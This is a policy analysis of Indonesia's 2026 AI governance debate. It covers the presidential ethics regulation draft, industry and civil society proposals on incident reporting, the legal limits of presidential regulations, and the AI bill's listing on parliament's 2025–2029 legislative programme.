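The US Chamber of Commerce made a broader case about the roadmap regulation. Two of its officials, Torres and Llewellyn (2026), call for oversight in proportion to risk, continuing talks with industry, and sector regulators that don't issue conflicting orders. They argue that how Indonesia governs AI will affect its bid to join the OECD and its appeal to investors. The ethics draft already does much of what they ask on proportionate rules. Conflicting orders are a more realistic concern, because Kuniawan also reports that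 experts expect overlapping requirements and see no settled enforcement authority.

Domestic caution is enough to explain the draft's lack of penalties. The Indonesian AI body KORIKA was asking the government to be careful about sanctions in September 2025, VOI reports, and Makarim found no express sanctions in February. Juwita reported pressure from American technology companies only in June, so that pressure is a doubtful explanation, though the companies could have lobbied earlier.

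### Civil society and incident reporting

Civil society groups want the opposite of what BSA wants on incident reporting. In their first position paper, published by the digital rights organisation EngageMedia (2025), they asked the government to base AI governance on human rights. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026), written for the digital rights group SAFEnet with contributors from several other organisations, sets out their later proposals for an implementing rule that Komdigi is drafting under the ethics regulation.

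The text they quote from the ministry's draft lets users complain to a director general or directly to the company, but the groups want to extend this right to anyone whom a system affects. That would solve the problem of the family that was refused a cash transfer. They also propose that companies should:

- acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and normally resolve it within 30 days
- report serious incidents within 72 hours of learning about them
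- keep records of a system's inputs and outputs for at least five years
- have a person with the power to reverse a decision review it on request, and give written reasons within 14 days
- correct proven harm within 90 days

People could also sue a company that ignored its duties, and would not have to file an incident report first. Several proposals cite the EU AI Act, so they would bring Indonesia closer to Europe on compliance as well as risk classes.

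BSA had already argued in its 2025 submission that companies report many such incidents under other rules. For example, if an AI system at a dam had a security failure, the operator might already have to notify the cybersecurity and infrastructure authorities. If the government insists on AI incident reports, BSA would limit them to high-risk systems that cause significant physical damage, safety risks or bodily harm. That limit is too narrow because it would exclude a family that wrongly lost its benefits and most victims of sexual deepfakes.

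The civil society definition has the opposite problem of being too broad. It covers direct and indirect harm across the whole life of a system, including the procurement of infrastructure. The paper cites water shortages near data centres in Batam and an alleged leak of data on 58 million students, but neither is clearly a failure of an AI system. Its more direct evidence comes from a media monitoring project that has recorded 123 incidents affecting 162 people since 2022. The count includes only cases that reached the press, so the real number is probably much higher. The 72-hour reports, the records and the human review seem worth having even if the ministry rejects the broad definition.

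### Could Indonesia enforce stricter rules?

Noer and Putra think that a highly punitive system would be almost impossible to run at present. Regulators are still building expertise, officials and businesses have limited understanding of AI, and Indonesia depends heavily on foreign providers that are hard to reach under its laws.

This is a good argument against licensing every high-risk system, but a weaker one against a few clear prohibitions and deadlines for answering complaints, which would need far fewer inspectors. Komdigi's temporary block on Grok also suggests that the ministry can pressure a foreign company, though blocking a whole service is a crude way to do it.

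The same two researchers worry that the framework, which the government drafted in 2025, is already out of date on AI agents. Institutions may be unable to audit their agents' decisions or verify who operates them, and public bodies may use AI-written code without knowing whether it is secure. Nezar's August remarks show the ministry has noticed the problem, but the published summaries of the January draft contain no rules specific to agents.

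Noer and Putra cite Australia's "Robodebt" scandal as a warning. An automated system averaged people's incomes and sent false debt notices to welfare recipients whose working hours varied. Robodebt is better evidence for human checks on cash transfers than for special rules on agents, since simple arithmetic caused the harm. For newer risks, Noer and Putra recommend testing agents in sandboxes and reviewing the rules every two or three years. If the reviews were every two years, the first could be due just as the two-year preparation period ended.

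## Does Indonesia need a separate AI law?

A presidential regulation can do much of what Indonesia wants from AI rules. But only a law can create AI-related criminal offences, shift the burden of proof in court, or set up a regulator that a president can't abolish alone. The government and parliament's Commission I both say they want such a law. On 8 December 2026 parliament added an AI bill to its legislative programme for 2025–2029, though it probably won't take the bill up in 2027.

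### What a presidential regulation cannot do

Article 15 of Law 12/2011, Indonesia's law on lawmaking, allows only laws and regional regulations to impose criminal penalties, including criminal fines. Neither the presidential regulation nor the sector rules that ministers would write under it could therefore impose them. Parliament has amended Law 12/2011 several times, including in 2022, according to DPR's *Program Legislasi Nasional Rancangan Undang-Undang Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), the decision that set the original legislative programme.

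Administrative fines are less clear-cut, because Article 15 covers only criminal penalties. In 2021 a presidential regulation on Covid-19 vaccination let officials fine people who refused a vaccine or withhold social assistance from them. But under the constitution only a law may restrict people's rights, and the Supreme Court can strike down a regulation that conflicts with a law. A company fined under a presidential regulation alone would have reasonable grounds to challenge the fine. It would be safer to tie the new duties to penalties already in a law, such as the fines of up to 2% of annual revenue in the Personal Data Protection Law. So the lack of penalties in the January ethics draft is partly a choice.

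The president has less power to change the rules on liability. A presidential regulation can't remove the Civil Code's requirement that claimants prove fault, because the code has the force of a law.

The president could create an AI agency or assign AI oversight to Komdigi without a new law, but the next president could undo either just as easily. Inspectors would also need a law authorizing them to search offices or seize records. Indonesia's competition commission and its financial regulator, OJK, both get their powers from laws.

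The ethics draft also covers parliament and the courts. Article 13 of Law 12/2011 allows a presidential regulation to carry out a law, a government regulation or the president's executive power, so the draft's authority over them is doubtful.

### What existing laws already reach

| Harm | Existing law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes used for fraud | The electronic transactions law makes it a crime to manipulate electronic information so that it looks authentic | Specific duties for companies that make image and video generators |
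| Misuse of personal data | The data protection law provides for fines, criminal penalties and compensation | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Unfair automated decisions | The data protection law lets people object to significant decisions made solely by automated means | Decisions that an official formally approves |
| Unreliable or insecure systems | The electronic transactions law makes operators responsible | Testing standards specific to AI |
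| Disputes over AI-generated works | The copyright law protects works by people | Who owns an AI system's output, or answers for it |

Existing law is strongest against people who deliberately misuse AI. In early 2025, for example, police used the electronic transactions law against a man accused of defrauding people with deepfakes of President Prabowo. Existing law is weakest when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended.

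Indonesia would need a law to divide compensation between the developer, provider and operator of an AI system when each blames the others. The ethics draft names these roles but could not divide compensation between them. RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Mohammad Ridwan Effendi of the Bandung Institute of Technology sees a different gap, because current law recognises only the responsibility of people and institutions. That problem is easier than dividing responsibility, since a person or an organisation develops, provides or operates every AI system in use.

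Parliament may close the copyright gap without an AI law. In October 2026 it was discussing a copyright bill that would cover AI works and digital platforms, according to *RUU Hak Cipta Dibahas, Karya AI hingga Platform Digital Bakal Diatur* (2026). If that bill passes, an AI law could leave out copyright.

### Positions from January to September 2026

Writing for parliament's research centre in January, Budiman supported a presidential regulation and did not ask for an AI law. He presented the roadmap as a way to apply the electronic transactions, data protection and copyright laws consistently, without replacing them, and wanted Commission I to press the government for an adaptive framework. A presidential regulation can deal with overlapping rules, but it can't fill the legal vacuum he finds in copyright, because it can't add to what the copyright law protects.

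In her remarks on 11 June, Minister Meutya Hafid was talking about the two presidential regulations, although the headline of Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) refers to "laws". She called them a "broad umbrella regulation" and invited each sector to write more detailed rules. CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026) supports this reading because it uses *regulasi*, a general word for rules, rather than *undang-undang*, which means a law.

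Meutya's main example was World App, which the government blocked in 2025 over its collection of biometric data. The service had paid many people to let it scan their eyes. The case is a good argument for clearer rules before a product launches, but a weak one for new powers, since the government blocked the app without an AI regulation.

Nezar Patria went further on 28 July, saying the government would draft a comprehensive AI law after putting the presidential regulation into effect, MLex reports. The law would fit alongside the data protection and electronic transactions laws and planned cybersecurity legislation. This is the clearest official commitment to a law, but MLex's summary gives no date for it, and the presidential regulation that must come first is already late.

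The Jakarta Post's editorial board was less willing to wait. Its September editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), called reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". Nezar would presumably agree in the long run, so they disagree mostly about when to start.

### The AI bill in parliament

Without waiting for the government, Commission I's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, asked Baleg, parliament's legislation body, on 17 November to put an AI bill on the national legislation programme, or Prolegnas. Prolegnas has a medium-term list for 2025–2029 and a shorter priority list for each year. Putra reports that Dave would accept the medium-term list if the bill could not go on the 2027 priority list.

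Dave argued that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, and further behind Europe and the United States. Of these, only Europe is a strong example of having a separate AI law. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

Baleg's chair, Bob Hasan, said the bill could go on the short-term list if it had an academic paper (*naskah akademik*), and on the medium-term list if it did not. An academic paper sets out the problem, the legal grounds for acting and what the bill should contain. Law 12/2011 requires one for nearly every bill, so the condition was not specific to AI. Commission I left it to Baleg to judge how urgent the bill was, because the commission was still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting.

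The lists changed twice over the next three weeks. On 25 November, Baleg and the government agreed on 62 priority bills for 2027: 45 from the DPR, 15 from the government and two from the regional chamber, the DPD (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya*). The medium-term list then had 210 bills, and the government's priorities included cybersecurity (Asmaaysi, 2026, *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027*). On 8 December, the full DPR approved 64 priority bills and 211 medium-term ones.

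The AI bill is on the medium-term list for 2025–2029. Faisol (2026), in *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas*, names it first among six DPR proposals. It is less certain whether the bill is also a priority for 2027. The headline of Anugrahadi (2026), *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu*, includes AI among the priority bills ("from AI to elections"). But Faisol's priority list groups Commission I's bills at the top, including one on broadcasting, and none of them is on AI. The headline writer may have merged the two lists. A medium-term listing alone is more likely because it also fits what Bob said about the academic paper, although a bill can appear on both lists.

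### From listing to enactment

Listing only gives the DPR permission to work on a bill. DPR's *Info Legislasi* outlines the later stages for a bill that starts in parliament, as this one would:

1. Parliament's experts prepare the academic paper and a draft at the request of a commission, a member or a party group.
2. Baleg harmonises the draft, checking it against other laws.
3. The full DPR adopts it as its own initiative.
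4. The DPR and the government debate it in detail. The DPD joins in if the subject falls within its remit.
5. The full DPR votes on the agreed text.

The president then has 30 days to sign the bill. Under the constitution it becomes law after that even without a signature, so the president's main influence comes during the debate, when the government can refuse to agree to the text.

A place on the priority list would not guarantee quick passage. Of the 67 priority bills for 2026, 44 were left over from 2025 (Trikarinaputri, 2025, *List of 67 bills in Indonesian parliament's 2026 Priority Legislation Program*). But the list can change during the year, and Baleg made six changes to the 2026 priorities partway through (Haniyah, *Baleg DPR Ubah dan Tambah Enam RUU dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2026*). Commission I could therefore ask again during 2027 if it had a paper ready.

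Parliament's procedure for making laws may change. In November, Baleg backed a 93-article bill on that procedure, which covers public participation, according to Utama (2026) in *Baleg DPR Setujui RUU Pembentukan UU Dibawa ke Paripurna sebagai Usul Inisiatif*.

### What a law would add

The best reason to pass a law is to give people a remedy. As civil society groups propose, a rule under the presidential regulation could let a family complain if it is wrongly refused a cash transfer. A law could also guarantee compensation, require the operator to prove it was not at fault, and let a regulator fine an agency or company that ignores complaints.

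A law could also set firmer limits on the state. The January draft requires only a legal basis for face recognition in public, but parliament could require a court order and limit the crimes for which police may use the technology. A president seems unlikely to impose equally durable limits on the security services by regulation.

Parliamentary scrutiny is an argument for a separate AI law only if the hearings are open. A bill would put party groups on the record and give outsiders a text to contest, which they have struggled to get from the ministry. But Commission I has not always worked in the open. In March 2025 its members discussed changes to the military law with the government at a Jakarta hotel, and parliament passed the changes within a week despite protests.

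### Reasons to wait

A presidential regulation is quicker to issue than a law, though by less than officials once hoped. The government sent the data protection bill to parliament in January 2020, and parliament passed it in September 2022. The AI regulations don't need a vote in parliament, but they have already taken well over a year since their public consultation.

A regulation is also easier to change than a law. That would help the government update the rules for AI agents, which the January draft barely covers, but it would let a president weaken protections quietly. Parliament could avoid most of this problem by putting rights, penalties and the regulator's powers in a law and leaving technical standards to lower-level regulations.

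Ismail Fahmi, who founded the social media analysis firm Drone Emprit, told either RRI or Antara in January that requirements for ethics reports and risk assessments should not apply uniformly, because they could hold back start-ups. His concern applies to either instrument, but a badly drafted law would do more damage because correcting it would take another act of parliament.

The most serious objection to a separate AI law is Indonesia's limited capacity to enforce it. When the data protection law took full effect in October 2024, the president had not yet set up the agency meant to enforce it. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. The opinion piece *Indonesia's cybersecurity needs more than a law* (Lebang, 2026) argues that existing instruments have gone unused, so the problem at the national cyber agency, BSSN, is not only a lack of authority. An AI law with heavy fines and no trained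 staff would probably be poorly enforced too. This is more a reason to fund a regulator alongside the law and give it few tasks at first than a reason to have no law.

The remaining argument is that Indonesia should learn from the presidential regulation first. This is sensible in principle, since incident reports could show which harms are common and which duties companies ignore. But the draft's two-year preparation period could run into early 2029, and parliament's term ends that October. Waiting for full results would leave the current parliament only a few months to pass a law.

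The DPR could instead commission the academic paper in 2027 and update it as evidence from the regulation becomes available. The paper would cost little and would not commit parliament to anything. Commission I would also have to say which powers it thinks are missing, which Dave did not specify in his reported case for the bill. A short bill on remedies, penalties, state surveillance and the regulator's powers would have a better chance of passing by 2029 than the comprehensive law Nezar described.
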